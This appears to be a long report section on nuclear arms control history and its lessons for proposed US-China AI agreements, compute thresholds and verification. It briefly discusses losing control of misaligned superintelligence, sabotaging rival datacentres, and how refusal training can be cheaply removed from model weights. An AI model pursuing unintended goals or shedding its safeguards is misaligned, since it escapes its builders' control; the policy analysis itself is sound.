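| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low and can take a very long, indirect route | Not covered |
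| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Crosses the ocean under water | Not covered |

Russia had little need of them against the defences of 2018. If an American first strike had destroyed 90 per cent of its 1,444 accountable warheads, about 144 would have survived. The 44 American interceptors, if each worked 70 per cent of the time, would have stopped about 31 of those, and Russia could still have landed more than 100.

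Putin said he was concerned that later defences might eventually make Russian missiles useless. That is a coherent reason to begin work early, since a new weapon takes ten years or more to develop, but it was probably not the only reason. Soviet engineers had begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, in response to SDI, and the design bureaus had an interest in continuing. The Sarmat was also meant to succeed the ageing SS-18, which Russia would have had to replace or retire whatever the United States did.

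In 2013 Obama proposed reducing deployed warheads by another third, and Putin turned him down. Russian officials cited American missile defences as one reason, along with accurate conventional weapons that might destroy Russian missiles without a nuclear attack.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence of the United States against missile attacks of every kind, whether from smaller states or from "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries, meaning Russia and China. Earlier administrations had said they were defending the country only against small attacks. The project, later named Golden Dome, would combine existing interceptors on land and at sea with new sensors and with interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have banned.

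The Pentagon's first detailed plan is more modest than the order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that by 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems into a defence against "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technologies, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

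Like SDI's space-based weapons, the orbiting interceptors would attack missiles in the boost phase. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and is within reach of any one launch site for only a few minutes. Suppose one in every 500 is close enough at a given moment. To stop ten missiles launched together from the same area, the United States would need 5,000 interceptors, even if every one worked. If an enemy added an eleventh missile there, the United States would need 500 more interceptors. This makes it very hard to meet Nitze's condition that a defence should be cheaper to expand than to overcome. Scoles notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that no such constellation exists yet.

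Twelve contractors passed ground tests of components in the summer of 2026, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. The Space Force plans to pay $3.2 billion in prizes to companies that pass successive tests, and would order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office judges it feasible.

Cost estimates differ so much partly because they are for different systems. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out all of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein puts the cost of his own programme at $185 billion over ten years. He says outside analysts do not understand its design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

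Funding for Golden Dome is also uncertain. In July 2025 Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence on top of the regular budget, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. Trump has asked for another $18 billion for Golden Dome in a separate spending bill, but in September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that the money was unlikely to come. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the head of the programme warned it would probably end without additional funding.

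Russia and China condemned the project as deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Later that month, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it, saying it would increase the risk of war in space. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States but saying it made talks on strategic stability more necessary.

The Federation of American Scientists considers a layered defence in space incompatible with accepting mutual vulnerability. It suggests that the United States could offer to give up the more ambitious parts of such a defence in return for Chinese concessions. Nixon bargained with Safeguard in a similar way, and doubts about funding from Congress could weaken Golden Dome as a bargaining chip too.

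### China's arsenal

American and Russian negotiators had been able to leave China out because its force was small. In 2002 it had about 20 ICBMs that could reach most of the United States. As recently as 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile to be in the low 200s of warheads. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) gives the most recent figures for the three countries, some of which are Lewis's own estimates.

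| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the stockpile | 3,748 (2023) | About 4,600 | More than 600 |
| Deployed ICBMs | 396 | 310 | 400 |
| Deployed SLBMs | 220 | About 160 | Up to 72 |
| Deployed heavy bombers | 43 | Up to 70 | About 20 |
| All deployed delivery vehicles | 659 | 540 | About 492 |

The figures for American and Russian delivery vehicles are those the two countries declared in September 2022, when they last exchanged data. China also has about 150 ICBM launchers without missiles, and Lewis expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

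American missile defences gave China a stronger reason to expand its arsenal than they gave Russia. If the United States had fired two interceptors at each of 20 Chinese warheads, and each interceptor had a 0.7 chance of success, fewer than two warheads would have got through on average, even without an American first strike. Against 400 warheads, the 44 American interceptors could stop only about 31.

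This does not prove that missile defence caused the expansion. Most of the expansion came more than 15 years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. China's leaders also had to consider American conventional weapons, a possible war over Taiwan and their country's wish to be treated as a great power. They have published very little about how they weighed these considerations.

### How the predictions of 2001 and 2002 turned out

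By 2026 there was enough evidence to judge most of the predictions made when the ABM Treaty ended.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sergeyev: a limited defence would grow into a global one aimed at Russia and China | The United States deployed only 44 long-range interceptors in more than 20 years. Golden Dome adopted the larger aim in 2025 but has not achieved it |
| Other Russian officials: Russia would leave arms treaties and put several warheads on its new ICBMs | Russia abandoned START II but kept to START I and joined New START. It began deploying a new MIRVed ICBM, the RS-24, around 2010 |
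| Pikayev: China would enlarge its missile force, and Russia might leave the INF Treaty | China did so, much later. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile |
| Putin: the withdrawal would not threaten Russia's security | He described American defences as a serious long-term threat in 2018 |
| Wolfowitz: there would be no arms race with Russia, and Alaska would have interceptor silos in 2004 | The Alaska site received its first interceptors in 2004. Deployed warheads fell until 2018, but Russia developed new kinds of weapon |
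| Congressional Research Service: Russia's ICBM warheads would fall steeply for lack of money | They did |

Wolfowitz was right about warhead numbers for at least 16 years. They fell, and the end of the ABM Treaty did not start a warhead race in that period. Russia's economy explains part of the decline, but the United States also made cuts, and Moscow signed New START without obtaining limits on missile defences.

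The Russian officials were right about the kinds of weapons Russia would build. Russia put MIRVs on new land-based missiles, which START II would have banned, and spent scarce money on ways to evade interceptors. It also refused to go below New START's limits. Under the theory behind the ABM Treaty, a small defence should produce a small response, so this record is consistent with the theory but is not a strong test of it. A working Golden Dome would be a much stronger test.

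### Suspension and expiry

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021. The first Trump administration wanted China to join, then offered Russia a short extension in return for new verification and a freeze on all warheads, but the two governments did not agree. Joe Biden and Putin extended the treaty by five years on 3 February. Article XIV allowed no further extension.

Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 28 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which also ended its data exchanges and notifications. The United States then withheld its own. Putin promised to observe the central limits, but demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. Russia therefore gave up verification because of the war in Ukraine,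 not because of missile defence, the reason it had reserved in 2010.

The end of inspections did particular damage because the treaty counted the warheads actually deployed on each missile. Under START I, which assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, analysts could have calculated the official total from a count of missiles alone. In January 2025 the State Department reported, based on national technical means, that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, but it had "high confidence" that there had been no large breach.

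On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026) describes reported talks between American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi on a six-month informal arrangement, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without one. Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Liang 2026).

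His under-secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said the next day that this treaty would have to limit all Russian nuclear weapons, including the new strategic ones and the short-range ones that New START had left out, as well as China's growing stockpile. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that his country would not take part "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. Trump had said in January that he would make an agreement with Russia alone, but his officials now proposed multilateral talks.

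The American position reflected a real difficulty, since a limit of 1,550 warheads that seemed enough to deter Russia might not seem enough to deter Russia and China together. But the United States could ask China to join without letting the limits on Russia lapse, and Putin's offer would have kept them for at least a year.

### How quickly the arsenals could grow

On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Both countries can add warheads faster than they can build missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads they could add.

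| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Up to 400 more warheads, which would take years | About 400 more |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 more in practice, over many months | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, within days or weeks for those already at the bases | Hundreds of weapons, relatively quickly |

The fastest of these increases, loading more weapons onto bombers, would have been lawful under New START because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it carried. The treaty mainly protected against the slower process of adding warheads to missiles. Military planners also have reasons not to load every missile fully. A submarine crew cannot fire only some of a missile's warheads, so filling every missile would leave a president with fewer options for a small strike.

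Congress had provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the US Navy had closed to comply with the treaty, and work could begin as early as March 2026. By early December neither government had announced an increase above the old limits. Without inspectors or data exchanges, a modest increase could remain secret for some time.

The two governments had not begun negotiations either. In September Peskov said that they should have started "yesterday" because the experts would need a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

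### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. Their statement, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. In the first, the leaders repeat an old formula, that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the second, they promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation. The rest of the statement covers the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts. Trump and Xi discussed AI separately.

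The declaration set no date for the dialogue and did not mention limits or negotiations. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball called it "woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The three countries had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, together with Britain and France, and the five had held occasional talks on nuclear policy since 2010, most recently in October, without agreeing on any limits.

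In one possible sign of movement, Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. Six days after the meeting, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would continue the work and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

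Lewis has proposed a first step that would require neither cuts nor inspections. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China would each promise to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, New START's old limit, as long as the other two did. All three countries are already below it, and satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers. Lewis concedes that the rule suits China's forces badly, because China has so many empty silos, and that it would not stop China from adding warheads. The Interim Agreement of 1972 had the same weakness. He argues that the pledge would still give the three governments time to negotiate before they commit money to larger forces, which are hard to cancel once budgeted.

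## 2023–2026: proposals for AI agreements on the same pattern

In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated over SALT I through the back channel, published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs* with the political scientist Graham Allison. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists the essay among several calls for international cooperation on superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. By contrast, in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to acquire artificial general intelligence, which would match people at the same tasks.

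Later proposals for restraint vary widely in how much they borrow from the Cold War treaties. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the ABM Treaty as a model for understandings between rivals not to fortify their datacentres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) borrows the treaty's wording on satellite monitoring, but its precedents for numerical limits are START I's warhead cap, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and a limit on nuclear tests. Baker's 2023 study takes its lessons on inspection from the missile and warhead treaties. Katzke and Futerman do not mention the ABM Treaty, though they cite a 1990 US-Soviet statement on strategic stability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from theories of how states make credible promises. The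 comparisons below between these last two papers and the ABM Treaty are this report's own.

### The conditions behind the 1972 bargain

The ABM Treaty depended on four conditions, none of which is peculiar to missiles.

| Condition | Missile defence in 1972 | The equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The system would cancel the rival's security | A nationwide defence might have stopped the few missiles that survived a first strike | A project that would leave the rival unable to protect itself |
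| The rival can respond | Either country could add warheads and decoys | The rival can sabotage the project or build its own |
| Giving the system up costs little | The available interceptors worked poorly, and Congress did not want to pay for them | The project must be worth little, or be too dangerous to be worth much |
| Talks continue on the rest | The Interim Agreement froze launchers, and Article XI promised further talks | Negotiations on AI systems outside the ban |

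*Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a May 2024 ChinaTalk essay, suggests another condition, arguing that Washington and Moscow negotiated seriously only once Soviet forces were close to parity. The essay calls it "absurd" to expect either the United States or China to hold back its AI before progress reaches "an obvious plateau". Parity in offensive missiles did help bring about SALT I. But the United States was well ahead in missile defence technology in 1972, and that lead was one of Moscow's reasons for wanting limits. Washington accepted them partly because Congress would not pay to exploit the lead.

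### Threatened sabotage and unprotected datacentres

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think the great powers are already in a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. They could have insiders tamper with the training data, attack the cooling system through its software or, at the extreme, bomb the datacentre. A government that expected this would have little reason to begin such a project.

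A builder might try to escape the threat by putting its datacentre deep underground. Like a missile shield, the bunker would harm nobody by itself, but it would take away the rival's means of responding. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want formal understandings that rule out such bunkers. They estimate that an underground datacentre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while remaining vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A builder would therefore give up little by promising not to build one, much as the United States gave up little by forgoing the rest of Safeguard.

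The paper describes the ABM Treaty as the result of both superpowers recognising that missile defences were destabilising, but neither Kissinger nor Laird accepted that theory. This helps the paper's proposal, because two governments could agree to leave their datacentres exposed without sharing a theory of stability, as long as each wanted to remain able to attack the other's.

The weakness of MAIM is its timing. A country with a secure second strike can wait, because it can retaliate even after an attack, but a country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. If Chinese intelligence thinks an American project will succeed in six to eighteen months, and sabotage takes three months to prepare, China has to start preparing within three months to be safe, even though the project may be more than a year from success or may never work. This is close to the "use them or lose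 them" pressure that the theory of stability was meant to remove.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments reduce the danger by spelling out in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat, and by putting large datacentres far from cities. Governments would also open their facilities to inspection, so that rivals could tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. Inspection would play the role that continuing talks played between the US and the Soviet Union, and the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept it.

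### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, published a complete draft agreement in fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries, and either could veto its decisions. The main limits apply to training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

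| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the compute used to train strong models of August 2025, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

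The draft also bans or controls research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹ (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵) five years later, which is low enough to need no permission. The Interim Agreement of 1972 failed in a similar way, because it limited launchers while engineers increased the number of warheads on each missile.

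Each article has precedents. The ban on interfering with another country's satellites and other national technical means follows the ABM Treaty. Chip declarations are modeled on START I, and factory monitoring and short-notice inspections are modeled on the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In START I and the Washington Naval Treaty, governments accepted caps below what they already had. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents prove only that such terms are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

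If superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, any project to build it would threaten the security of every other country. Under the draft agreement, members could, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed.

The agreement would require much larger sacrifices than the ABM Treaty did in 1972, and governments would have to make them on the basis of a disputed forecast. Members could still run existing models and develop specialised ones, for medicine or self-driving cars for instance. But Scher and colleagues concede that members would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and the United States would give up its lead. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses, but accept that neither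 government was worried enough to agree.

Leaving would also be harder. A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", the phrase used in the ABM Treaty. It would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These conditions would prevent an exit like the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, but they might also deter governments from joining. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route that begins with transparency measures, which is closer to how the nuclear treaties developed.

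### Would each country hold back if the other did?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be disastrous on its supporters' own assumptions. Those supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival might attack before the project was finished. The builder might also lose control of a system more powerful than any army. If the builder kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's democracy.

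Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if its rival does and builds only for fear of being left behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by building no matter what the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

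If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and building is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this figure, but it illustrates their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. Other payoffs give very different results.

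| Payoffs | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | 11 per cent |
| Building alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 50 per cent |
| Being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0 | 72 per cent |
| Building alone is worth 12 instead of 2 | Even certainty is not enough |

The argument therefore depends on two conditions: a state must gain little by building superintelligence alone, and being left behind must not be much worse than a race. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would reduce the gain because it would endanger its builder too. Missile defence carried no similar risk, since an interceptor that missed its target did not attack the side that launched it. If leaders took the danger of misalignment seriously, they would have a reason for restraint that Nixon and Brezhnev lacked, and they would lose less by giving up superintelligence.

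Fear of a rival can still outweigh the danger of losing control. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an American government might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it built one, but a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if America did not. If it considered the two outcomes equally bad, it would build. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect officials in a race to tolerate risks of 10 per cent or more. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

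The treaty Katzke and Futerman have in mind would cover only the most advanced general-purpose AI projects, leaving military drones, cyberweapons and tools for designing bioweapons to separate agreements. This would limit what the parties have to give up and leave subjects for further talks, as the ABM Treaty did.

### Giving up the ability to dominate

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do by itself if it were about to move far ahead in AI. They worry that a rival might start a war to prevent American dominance. Their strategy of restraint is to convince rivals that the United States would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made that easy.

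Ordinary gestures of goodwill would not be very convincing, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would gladly pay for them until it was strong enough to act. A deposit that it would forfeit for bad behaviour, such as AI chips held in another country, is more promising but might look small compared with the gains from dominance. Even a sincere government cannot vouch for its successors, and rivals could point to George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which Nixon had signed.

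Patell and Guest therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of dominating other countries instead of making it less attractive. The United States might build only AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for domination, or that refused to use them against other countries even if their operators told them to. This resembles the central feature of the ABM Treaty, in which the two governments agreed not to have a nationwide missile defense, rather than promising not to exploit one.

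Patell and Guest describe serious difficulties. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse prohibited requests, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Rivals would also have to be confident that no secret system existed. An AI barred from designing weapons might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. A country escaping its 1972 commitment needed years to build large radars in plain view, whereas removing a model's restrictions could be much faster and entirely hidden.

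One of their more speculative ideas, "active shields", conflicts with the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty. These weapons can fire only in response to aggression, so a country could not use them to attack. But strategists considered interceptors destabilising even though they are also purely defensive. An active shield could likewise protect a country that had struck first with other weapons, so rivals would also need assurances about the rest of the American arsenal.

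The concession might be acceptable, because Patell and Guest think the United States would benefit from avoiding a war. But a guarantee broad enough to work could also block useful scientific research. The strategy also lacks the reciprocal limits that made the 1972 bargain attractive to both sides. It may be most likely to succeed when rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, since modest reassurance could then be enough to make war look like the worse choice.

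### Markets, companies and a lead that might last

An interceptor has one use and one customer, while companies sell AI for almost every kind of work. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They think a ban on superintelligence would be easier because a project to build it would look different from most commercial development, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. This argument weakens as ordinary products approach the banned level of capability, because companies and their customers then have more to lose from a limit.

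Patell and Guest argue that private developers matter less than they first seem to. The American government can buy AI from companies, and in 2025 it made awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may not distinguish between American companies and the government anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. Contractors also built Safeguard, but only the government wanted to buy it, so Congress could end the programme by refusing to pay. AI companies have other customers, so a government would have to forbid their work by law. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1998 American statute that bound private firms to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

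A more serious difference is that one side might gain a decisive lead in AI. A country facing a missile shield could restore its position by adding warheads, even years later. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems doing AI research by themselves might compress a decade of progress into a year. A rival that fell behind then might never be able to respond, so it would have to reach an agreement or attack before that happened. Patell and Guest are less sure that such a lead is possible, because the leader would have to make itself almost safe from nuclear retaliation. If they are right, a rival could still respond, and AI would be closer to the missile case.

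### The case against an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat. In their view, American courts would hold American companies to it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also think Beijing wants limits because it is behind and would like to slow the leader down. As precedents, they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance.

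The Soviet Union had a mixed record of compliance. It broke the ABM Treaty by building the Krasnoyarsk radar, which American satellites found early, but it apparently kept to SALT II's limit on MIRVed ICBMs. China's motives in an AI agreement would depend on the kind of limit. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and Moscow rejected an arms freeze in 1964 for the same reason. A single ceiling for everyone, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would let China catch up to that level.

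Dodge and Hochberg's more fundamental objection is that AI is not a weapon that governments can count and cap, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email. (They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing this passage.) They would instead have the United States deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud services. This policy also requires governments to know where the chips are, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement is leaky. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, export controls will suffer too, though they may still slow a rival even when some chips get through, whereas partial compliance would ruin a treaty. Whether governments could count and monitor AI well enough for a treaty is a separate technical question.

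*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, gives two other warnings. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The convention had no inspections, however, so this example shows the danger of unverified bans, not of all bans. The institute supports continued talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but not binding limits, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

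In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep the talks modest. Technical experts from both governments would exchange methods for testing AI models and for reducing risks such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas go too far until the two governments have rebuilt some trust.

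Their approach resembles the parallel withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, which worked best for weapons that neither military much needed. Parallel action is unlikely to stop a government from building something it badly wants. A modest dialogue could still lead to more. William Foster raised the idea of ABM limits over lunch in January 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty more than eight years later.

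### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each said that humans, not AI systems, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Each government already favoured this policy for its own reasons, and neither made its commitment depend on the other's.

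Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences, but none were Chinese, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Trump and Xi met in Beijing the next month. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from "nonstate actors", and China's foreign ministry confirmed that they would begin an intergovernmental dialogue.

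After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel can help prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, when they also met Putin for talks that touched on nuclear risks. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that having guardrails for AI was good, according to Reuters. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement released after the talks included that commitment.

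## 2023–2026: whether AI limits could be counted and verified

SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count them, although the warheads would do the damage. Limiting AI involves a similar choice, since the danger comes from what a model can do, which satellites cannot observe. Many proposals, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, therefore limit training compute instead.

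### Why training compute is the usual unit

The compute in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Ten thousand of them would need 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors who know how many chips a developer has and how long it ran them can estimate the total without seeing the model or its training data.

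A large training run also needs a lot of electricity, cooling and networking. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls it a "reasonably visible industrial event" that can produce evidence before the model is finished. The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated, so governments might also track the chips from the factory, as START I did with mobile missiles.

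### Better models under the same cap

Better algorithms can undermine a compute cap, much as MIRVs undermined the launcher freeze of 1972, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in what the research group Epoch AI calls software efficiency. At that rate, lowering a threshold tenfold would make up for only about two years of progress.

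On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally guessed much higher. Laws in California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, according to the Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

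In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. The disclosure also matters less if the threshold is low. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a model trained with 10²⁵ would still use ten times their limit. But a lower threshold covers more ordinary work and requires inspectors to find smaller groups of chips.

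Developers can also improve results by using more computing power after training. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers and can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer. Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. To restrict this practice, governments would have to limit how companies run finished models for customers, which would be much more costly than limiting a few large training runs.

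Improvements in algorithms are harder to detect than MIRVs were. Washington could tell from Soviet test flights when the number of launchers had stopped being a good measure of Soviet strength, but a company can improve its training methods without any such visible test.

### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure closer to what models can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) explains that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data. In this first stage, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers test it on text it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each piece that came next. The average of −ln p over the text is the model's loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that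 power.

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. At a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which they teach a model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant by rewarding good results.

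Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

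OpenAI may reach that range soon. The evaluation organisation METR examined the scores, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that they fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and have fallen by 0.156 a year since. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had already reached 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would go from there to below 0.70 in about two and a half months, which leaves little time to agree on a limit at that level.

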